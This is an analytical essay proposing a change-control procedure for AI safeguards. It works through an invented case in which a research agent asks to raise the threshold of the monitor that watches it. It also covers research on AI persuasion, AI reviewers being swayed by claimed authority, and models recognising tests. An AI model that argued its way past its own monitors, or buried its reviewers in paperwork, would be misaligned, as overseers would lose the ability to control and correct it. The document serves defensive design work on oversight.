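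When nobody objects to a plan, some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has found this a poor substitute for real disagreement. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that appeared to come from other participants, one of whom seemed to favour a high award and the rest a low one. The arguments were identical for everyone, but some participants believed that the dissenter held this opinion and others that the experimenter had assigned it. An earlier, similar comparison found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

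In an experiment published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion contradicted it and one whose opinion was unknown. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions people produced, the genuine dissenter did better than all three. Nemeth said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

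Later work mostly supports this. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups often look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement among members prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. But a devil's advocate may still be useful when members already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked groups to divide money between two options over several rounds. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing choice if their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role makes it easier for people who already disagree to say so.

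These experiments measure how people think and what groups choose, but not whether a dissenter can stop a decision. Roger Boisjoly's dissent at Thiokol was genuine, but four managers had the authority to overrule it and did.

### Failures at classification, and changes made in small steps

The claim that many failures occur at classification has good support. In four of the six decisions in the table, the change got through because of how someone classified it or because it never reached the people who should have classified it. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures fit the same pattern.

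Classification suits an advocate because it takes little work and few people look at it. At a typical US reactor, roughly 99 in 100 screened proposals never reach the eight criteria, and presumably most of them should not. But licensees do not have to keep screening records, so screening can leave less evidence than any other step, even though it removes the most proposals from review.

There is less evidence that a series of small changes can win approval when one large change would not. The clearest case is NASA's gradual acceptance of O-ring damage, and another is OpenAI's GPT-4o update, whose parts were tested separately. The dose limits in section 50.59 would also allow small changes to add up, though this is based on arithmetic rather than a recorded failure.

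Some very large changes also passed in a single step, including the San Onofre steam generators and the MCAS redesign. A large change can pass easily if someone describes it as minor or familiar. Comparing every version with the original, as the FDA recommends for medical AI, would catch gradual drift like that at NASA, but not a large change that never reaches the comparison.

### Refusals leave little trace

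Outsiders cannot tell how often advocates fail to get a change approved, or how many accidents those rejections prevented. The only record of a rejection may be a form in a company's files, whereas a commission may publish hundreds of pages about a change that killed people.

The refusals that do become public are often ones that somebody overturned. The FAA reversed its rejection of Boeing's change to the 787's lightning protection after a week, and Thiokol reversed its recommendation against launching Challenger after a little over two hours. OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rarer case of a public refusal that followed internal objections.

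People also sometimes drop a change before formally requesting approval, as when nuclear licensees abandon one that would need a licence amendment. These decisions show that a review requirement can deter people, but not that it deters the right changes.

Approval rates do not settle the question either, because a high rate could mean that reviewers are weak or that applicants have learned to submit only what will pass. Moore and colleagues note that the vast majority of real audit reports endorse the client's accounts without reservation. The auditors in their experiment, which deliberately used borderline cases, rejected the proposed accounting about three-quarters of the time.

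### When the advocate is an AI

AI models are now more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text conversations with members of the public. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI.

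The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

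The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

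In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had already studied what makes models persuasive, using 19 models and 76,977 participants. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27 per cent more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16 per cent inaccurate. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so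 the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. An AI agent could therefore write a misleading case for a change without trying to deceive anyone.

People can also overwhelm a reviewer with documents, as the files on San Onofre's steam generators and MCAS showed. But a company has to pay engineers to write those documents, while an AI can produce them at almost no cost. An AI can also rewrite a rejected request as often as the system allows, and each new version is another chance of a mistaken approval, just as each retest of a medical model is another chance for it to pass by mistake.

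### How far this carries over to technical reviewers

The participants in these experiments were survey volunteers discussing politics or a small donation, with no written criteria and no duty to check what they read. The effect should be smaller on a careful reviewer, who can ask for a test result and wait a week for it. But knowing more about the topic helped participants only a little. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 points among more knowledgeable ones.

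The AI's effect on opinion also mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is reassuring for elections held long after a conversation but less so for change control, where an approval takes effect as soon as the reviewer gives it. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A reviewer who reads a short written request may therefore be harder to sway than one who discusses it with the AI arguing for it.

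There is little direct evidence on expert readers. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32 per cent of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. The experiment used an older model and tested whether reviewers could recognise AI writing, not whether they would approve a bad argument. *Phantom Evidence* argues more generally that a claim's convincing appearance is evidence for it only if convincing claims tend to be true. Generative models weaken that connection because their training rewards output that people find plausible.

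An organisation might use AI reviewers to cope with the volume, but studies of them show mixed results. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compared edits that broke a paper's reasoning with edits that left it sound. Faulty reasoning had no significant effect on the reviews from any of the systems tested. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. Some said the AI made important criticisms that every human reviewer had missed. One thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but that the human reviews included points that come only from years of experience.

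Both findings can be true, because an AI can write several useful comments and still miss the flaw that invalidates the argument. The 2026 study also used newer models, including GPT-5.2, and developers have since released more capable ones.

AI reviewers may also defer to people who sound important. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that the same argument changed an AI's decision in about 10 per cent more cases when it appeared to come from a senior clinician than from a medical student. Repeated pressure and claims of a good track record also influenced its decisions. A plausible but fabricated opinion could move the AI from a right answer to a wrong one. If an AI agent can describe its own authority or past success in a change request, an AI reviewer may give those claims more weight than they deserve.

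None of these studies tested an AI's argument for a safety change on qualified people who had the power to refuse it and written criteria for deciding. It is reasonable to expect that a large volume of arguments will persuade overloaded reviewers, but nobody has measured how well this works.

### When the advocate is right

An advocate may be right and the existing rule may be wrong, so reviewers should not simply become harder to persuade. Amoco was right about needless shutdowns despite its commercial interest, and the prospect of a licence amendment discouraged possible improvements at San Onofre. Reviewers whom nobody could persuade would have blocked good changes along with bad ones, and they could not have corrected their own mistakes.

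The same applies to AI advocates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI led people to give up conspiracy beliefs, so an AI's use of facts can correct errors as well as spread them. An AI agent might notice that a filter blocks urgent security fixes, or that a monitor misses a whole class of attacks. Its developer would want to hear that argument and act on it if tests confirmed it.

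A good reviewer changes their mind when the substance of a case changes, not when only its wording or author does. In the study of faulty reasoning, changing the substance of papers made no significant difference to the AI reviewers' reviews, while in the clinical study, changing who was speaking shifted the AI reviewers' decisions. An organisation could test its human reviewers in both ways. A reviewer who refused every request would fail the test of substance, because correcting a flaw would not change the answer.

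## A change-control procedure for AI safeguards

A reviewer judging a proposed change to a safeguard needs an approved account of what the safeguard does and why that is enough. A nuclear plant's safety analysis report provides this account. The closest equivalent in AI is the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Safety cases as a baseline

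Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers should start a safety case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system. Safety cases for advanced AI have mostly argued more narrowly that tests of a finished model found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers also test their products, but they argue that an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written only to confirm a decision is "paper safety". If nobody updates the case, it also fails as a baseline, because reviewers will compare each change with an outdated description of the system.

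Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a case should adapt to its context. But change control needs some fixed parts, so a developer could let the argument evolve while keeping its numerical limits the same until someone independent agrees to change them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how staff might use an evolving safety case. Engineers could consult it when deciding whether to train a model to refuse a certain kind of request. If someone published a way round the safeguards, the response team could check whether the case already covered it.

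*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example for safeguards. Its hypothetical developer wants to show that its chatbot does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold set beforehand. The developer pays a team of testers, who own no shares in the company, to try to get harmful requests past the safeguards. It uses the time this takes them to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up, and so how much harm to expect. The testing continues after release, and the developer allows itself a month to act if the forecast risk approaches the threshold. In one simulation where every safeguard suddenly failed, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

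One claim in this safety case is that the safeguards will be "kept in place for the duration of the deployment, or improved". The evidence is that the developer has policies for responding to rising risk, and that outsiders probably could not remove the safeguards. The case does not cover an employee or internal AI agent who has a good argument for loosening a safeguard, and change control could supply the missing evidence.

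### What OpenAI and others have proposed

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

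卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines more fully. Someone else on the team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which those running the training must answer. A senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate its plan for pausing the affected runs.

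A written objection that someone has to answer improves on OpenAI's review of GPT-4o in April 2025, although an assigned critic may help less than someone who really disagrees. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that one level of management didn't hold them all. He also doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

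According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal left open who would enforce this.

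These proposals mostly require a review when a model starts training, moves to a new stage or becomes more capable. An edit to a monitor can weaken protection without changing the model, so it might not trigger a review.

Some work on AI agents in finance comes closer to change control. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends that banks treat any edit to an agent's system prompt as a model change that requires validation. A registry would store a digital fingerprint of each approved prompt, and software would suspend an agent whose prompt did not match. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes lending agents that can rewrite their own instructions but cannot retrain the underlying model. An edited instruction can have a stated cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it, whereas retraining changes a model in ways that nobody can list separately. The system's 540 test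 logs all passed a check for missing or reordered records, but the experiments did not include a human approver.

Researchers have borrowed other ideas from nuclear regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals on liability, incident reporting and making developers prove that risks stay below set limits.

### A request to raise a monitor's threshold

None of these proposals describes every step of a change to a safeguard, from request to record. The rest of this section does so with an example in which the developer, its figures and its rules are invented.

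The developer's AI agents do research on its computers and take 1 million actions a day. Ten of these are harmful, such as deleting data without permission. A monitor scores every action and alerts a person if the score passes a threshold. It detects 95 per cent of the harmful actions and also raises 1,000 false alarms a day. One of the research agents proposes a higher threshold. Its replay of a month of logs shows that false alarms would fall to 400 a day. Tests on known harmful actions show that detection would fall to 90 per cent.

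The agent has a reasonable case. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, the change would save 100 hours of work a day. False alarms can also stop research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

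How large the change looks depends on the measure:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 1,000 | 400 |
| Actions classified correctly | 99.90% | 99.96% |
| Alerts that are real | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmful actions detected | 95% | 90% |
| Harmful actions missed a day | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmful actions missed a year | about 183 | 365 |
| Chance of at least one miss on a given day | 40% | 65% |

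The first three measures improve. The agent could truthfully write that accuracy would rise and that the monitor would miss only one more harmful action in every 2 million actions. An opponent could truthfully describe the same change as doubling the number of harmful actions that get through. The last row assumes that the monitor's chance of missing one harmful action does not depend on whether it misses another.

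The developer should choose the measure when it installs the monitor, based on what the monitor is for. If it waits until it receives the request, whoever argues better may get to choose. Here the measure should be the number of harmful actions missed a day. If the agents' activity doubled and the share of harmful actions stayed the same, misses would double to 1 a day without any change to the threshold, but the detection rate would stay the same.

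### Baseline, screening and criteria

The baseline for this monitor can be a few pages long. It records the version and threshold in use, the actions the monitor covers, the other safeguards that rely on it, and the tests that produced the 95 per cent figure. It also sets a limit of 2 missed harmful actions a day. The team that runs the research agents cannot edit the baseline.

At screening, someone asks whether the proposal could affect what the monitor detects or records, or how quickly people can respond. A new threshold clearly does, even if the change is only one number in a settings file. Software can enforce this step by blocking the monitor from running with a threshold that is not in a registry, much as *Recursive Governance* recommends for prompts. The developer also keeps a record of every proposal it screens out.

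The developer has adapted its criteria from section 50.59. A change needs independent approval if it would do any of the following:

1. use more than a tenth of the gap between the current number of missed harmful actions and the limit;
2. let a harmful action go further before anyone can stop it;
3. make possible a type of failure that the safety case does not cover;
4. make a safeguard depend on another safeguard, or on the model it watches;
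5. change how the developer measures any of these things.

The monitor now misses 0.5 harmful actions a day, so the gap is 1.5 and a change may add up to 0.15. The agent's proposal would add 0.5, so it needs approval. Under the nuclear industry's numerical test for equipment malfunctions, it would not. That test requires permission only if the likelihood of a malfunction more than doubles, and the chance that this monitor misses a harmful action would exactly double, from 5 to 10 per cent. A developer therefore has to justify its own figures rather than just copy the nuclear ones.

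The limit of 2 a day would make sense only if the harmful actions were minor. If one of them might release a dangerous model to the public, the developer would need a separate, far lower limit for such actions.

### Author and approver

The monitor watches the agent that is requesting the change, so the agent is arguing for less supervision of itself. That may not be its aim, but the developer cannot assume so. The agent can make the request and supply its data, but a person outside the research team writes the evaluation and repeats the tests on cases the agent has not seen. *TactiNavi* (2026) describes a similar separation for an AI game coach that revises itself, with a fixed release test on new cases kept apart from the development of each revision. A large drop in the measured gain on that test is a sign that the improvement was not real.

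The evaluator can also examine exactly which alerts the developer would lose. The lower threshold already flags every action that the higher one would flag, so the change only removes alerts. Each month it would remove about 18,000 false alarms and 15 real ones. The evaluator finds the real ones in the past month's records and reads them. If all 15 were trivial, that would support the change, but an attempt to switch off logging among them would count heavily against it.

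This reading might lead the developer to propose sending these alerts to a second automated check instead of dropping them. If that check caught four out of five of the harmful actions among them, misses would rise by 0.1 a day, which is within the allowance. This safer version would therefore qualify for a quicker route to approval under the criteria.

The approver decides whether the original request can go ahead. As with the Navy's technical authority, the approver is not responsible for the research budget or schedule. They receive a one-page form with the agreed measures, the evaluator's results and the best argument against the change, and do not discuss the request with the agent. The agent's side has to show that the change is acceptable, so the approver can refuse it without proving it dangerous. After a refusal, the agent can resubmit the request only with new evidence.

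### Release, rollback and the running total

Suppose the 15 lost detections turn out to be minor and the approver accepts the change. The developer first applies the new threshold to a tenth of its agents for a week. If the estimates are right, it should expect only 0.35 extra misses in that time, with about a 70 per cent chance of none, so an uneventful week would prove little. The developer learns more by planting several hundred known harmful test actions in a sealed-off part of the trial and counting how many the monitor catches. Before the trial starts, it decides what result will end it.

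Restoring the old threshold takes seconds, but it may not produce the same alerts as before if someone has since retrained the monitor. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends reversing code, prompts and policies as one unit, which would avoid this problem. The developer may also need to stop the agents while it investigates. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" can halt further model output in its research work within 35 seconds. During the trial, the monitor also records the alerts it would have raised at the old threshold, so investigators can trace what it let through.

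The record contains the request, the test results, the objections and the answers to them, and the approver's name. The developer keeps the same record for rejected requests, so an auditor could see how often the approver rejects changes and whether a rejected change later came back under another description.

The developer also keeps a running total of the extra misses it has allowed since the last full review of the safety case, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. Small changes can go ahead without the approver until together they have added 0.3 misses a day. After that, even the smallest change needs a full review. The developer subtracts improvements from the total only after testing them, so that a promised gain can't offset a real loss.

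### Objections to the procedure

Nuclear change control starts from a detailed description of the plant. AI developers have no equivalent, because nobody can describe a large model the way an engineer describes a pump, and the next version may behave differently. A developer can still start with one safeguard, such as a monitor, and specify what it should catch and how to test it. This doesn't require explaining how the monitored model works, as long as the developer repeats the tests for each new model. The approach is adequate for a single monitor but not for a whole AI system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that safety depends on the interactions among many processes, including filters, identity checks and incident response. Good specifications for each safeguard would not show that the safeguards work well together.

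The procedure also relies on failure rates that developers barely know. If the evaluator had only 100 known harmful actions and the monitor caught 90 of them at the new threshold, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 a day. With 1,000 test actions and 900 caught, the range narrows to roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Reading ordinary logs at random would not help much, since the monitor at present misses only one harmful action in every 2 million actions overall. The developer can run larger tests and base its decision on the worst plausible figure. By contrast, the nuclear industry's handbook treats an uncertain increase as negligible.

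Larger tests do not solve the problem if they leave out a kind of harm nobody has thought of, or if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Clymer and colleagues dismissed the possibility that their hypothetical chatbot would behave differently in tests, partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough. That assumption is harder to defend for more capable models. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests, but there is no adequate way yet to deal with a model that can hide that it recognises them.

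Changes to AI systems can also come every day, too often for a committee to review each one. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. The developer could get its retraining method approved once and then release each version that passes fixed tests, as makers of medical AI can. *The CASE Framework* would have people approve actions in advance only when the consequences are serious, partly to prevent rubber-stamping. These approaches handle the number of changes fairly well, but *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that neither the FDA's plans nor the EU's rules explicitly call for a failure-rate claim about future versions. If one in 20 retrained monitors is faulty and the tests catch nine in ten of those, daily retraining will release a faulty one roughly twice a year.

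AI agents can produce more paperwork than people can read. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about asking people to approve agents' actions, and adds that a series of steps that each look harmless can together break a rule. The one-page form, the running total and the limit on repeat requests all help, because an agent gains nothing by writing more. They help less with checking the evidence behind the form. Someone still has to confirm that the tests measured the right thing, and if AI writes the tests and most of the code, a person may have no practical way to do so. Slowing changes to the pace of the available reviewers would solve this, but it is expensive, and a company under competitive pressure may not keep it up.

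David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. But he blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including a former co-leader of its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns, according to *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* in the Financial Express. Whoever is right, a dissent report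 is of little use if its author fears the consequences of writing it. A procedure can require a company to obtain and answer the report, but it cannot make the author feel safe. Having someone the company does not employ write the report would help, though an outsider may know less about the system.

### Whether tightening should need less review

Strict review can delay changes that strengthen a safeguard. If the monitor is missing a new kind of attack, the developer should not wait a week for approval to fix it. A change that tightens the safeguard can reasonably take effect after quick automated tests, with a full review a few days later. It still needs those tests, because the CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and Cloudflare's change of December 2025 caused outages even though both were meant to protect customers.

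The rule also needs to cover what happens when the emergency ends. Staff might hesitate to tighten a safeguard if undoing the change always counted as a loosening, but if it never did, they could remove a protection long after everyone had come to rely on it. The procedure could therefore set a deadline for reversing an emergency tightening. Staff could return to the approved baseline without a new evaluation until that date, when the stricter setting would become the baseline.

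Some changes tighten a safeguard in one area and loosen it in another. A retrained classifier may catch more requests about one weapon and fewer about another, while its overall score improves. The developer could count a change as a tightening only if no baseline measure gets worse. This would send some good changes to full review, but it would stop a change's advocate from using an average to hide a worse result.

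The monitor's threshold is a harder case, because raising it could make the whole system safer. Suppose reviewers who face about 1,000 alerts a day act correctly on 80 per cent of the real ones. The monitor detects 9.5 harmful actions a day, so the reviewers stop 7.6. With a higher threshold, the monitor would detect only 9, but the reviewers would face about 400 alerts. If they were less tired as a result and acted correctly on 90 per cent of the real ones, they would stop 8.1. Raising the threshold would reduce the total harm as long as the reviewers' success rate rose to at least 84.5 per cent.

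This would be the agent's best argument, and the developer could test it by planting known harmful actions among the alerts at both volumes. Until then, the reviewers' improvement is only a prediction, while the tests have already shown that the monitor would detect less. The developer should therefore treat the request as a loosening, but the approver should be willing to grant it if the reviewers improve enough to offset the monitor's loss of detection.
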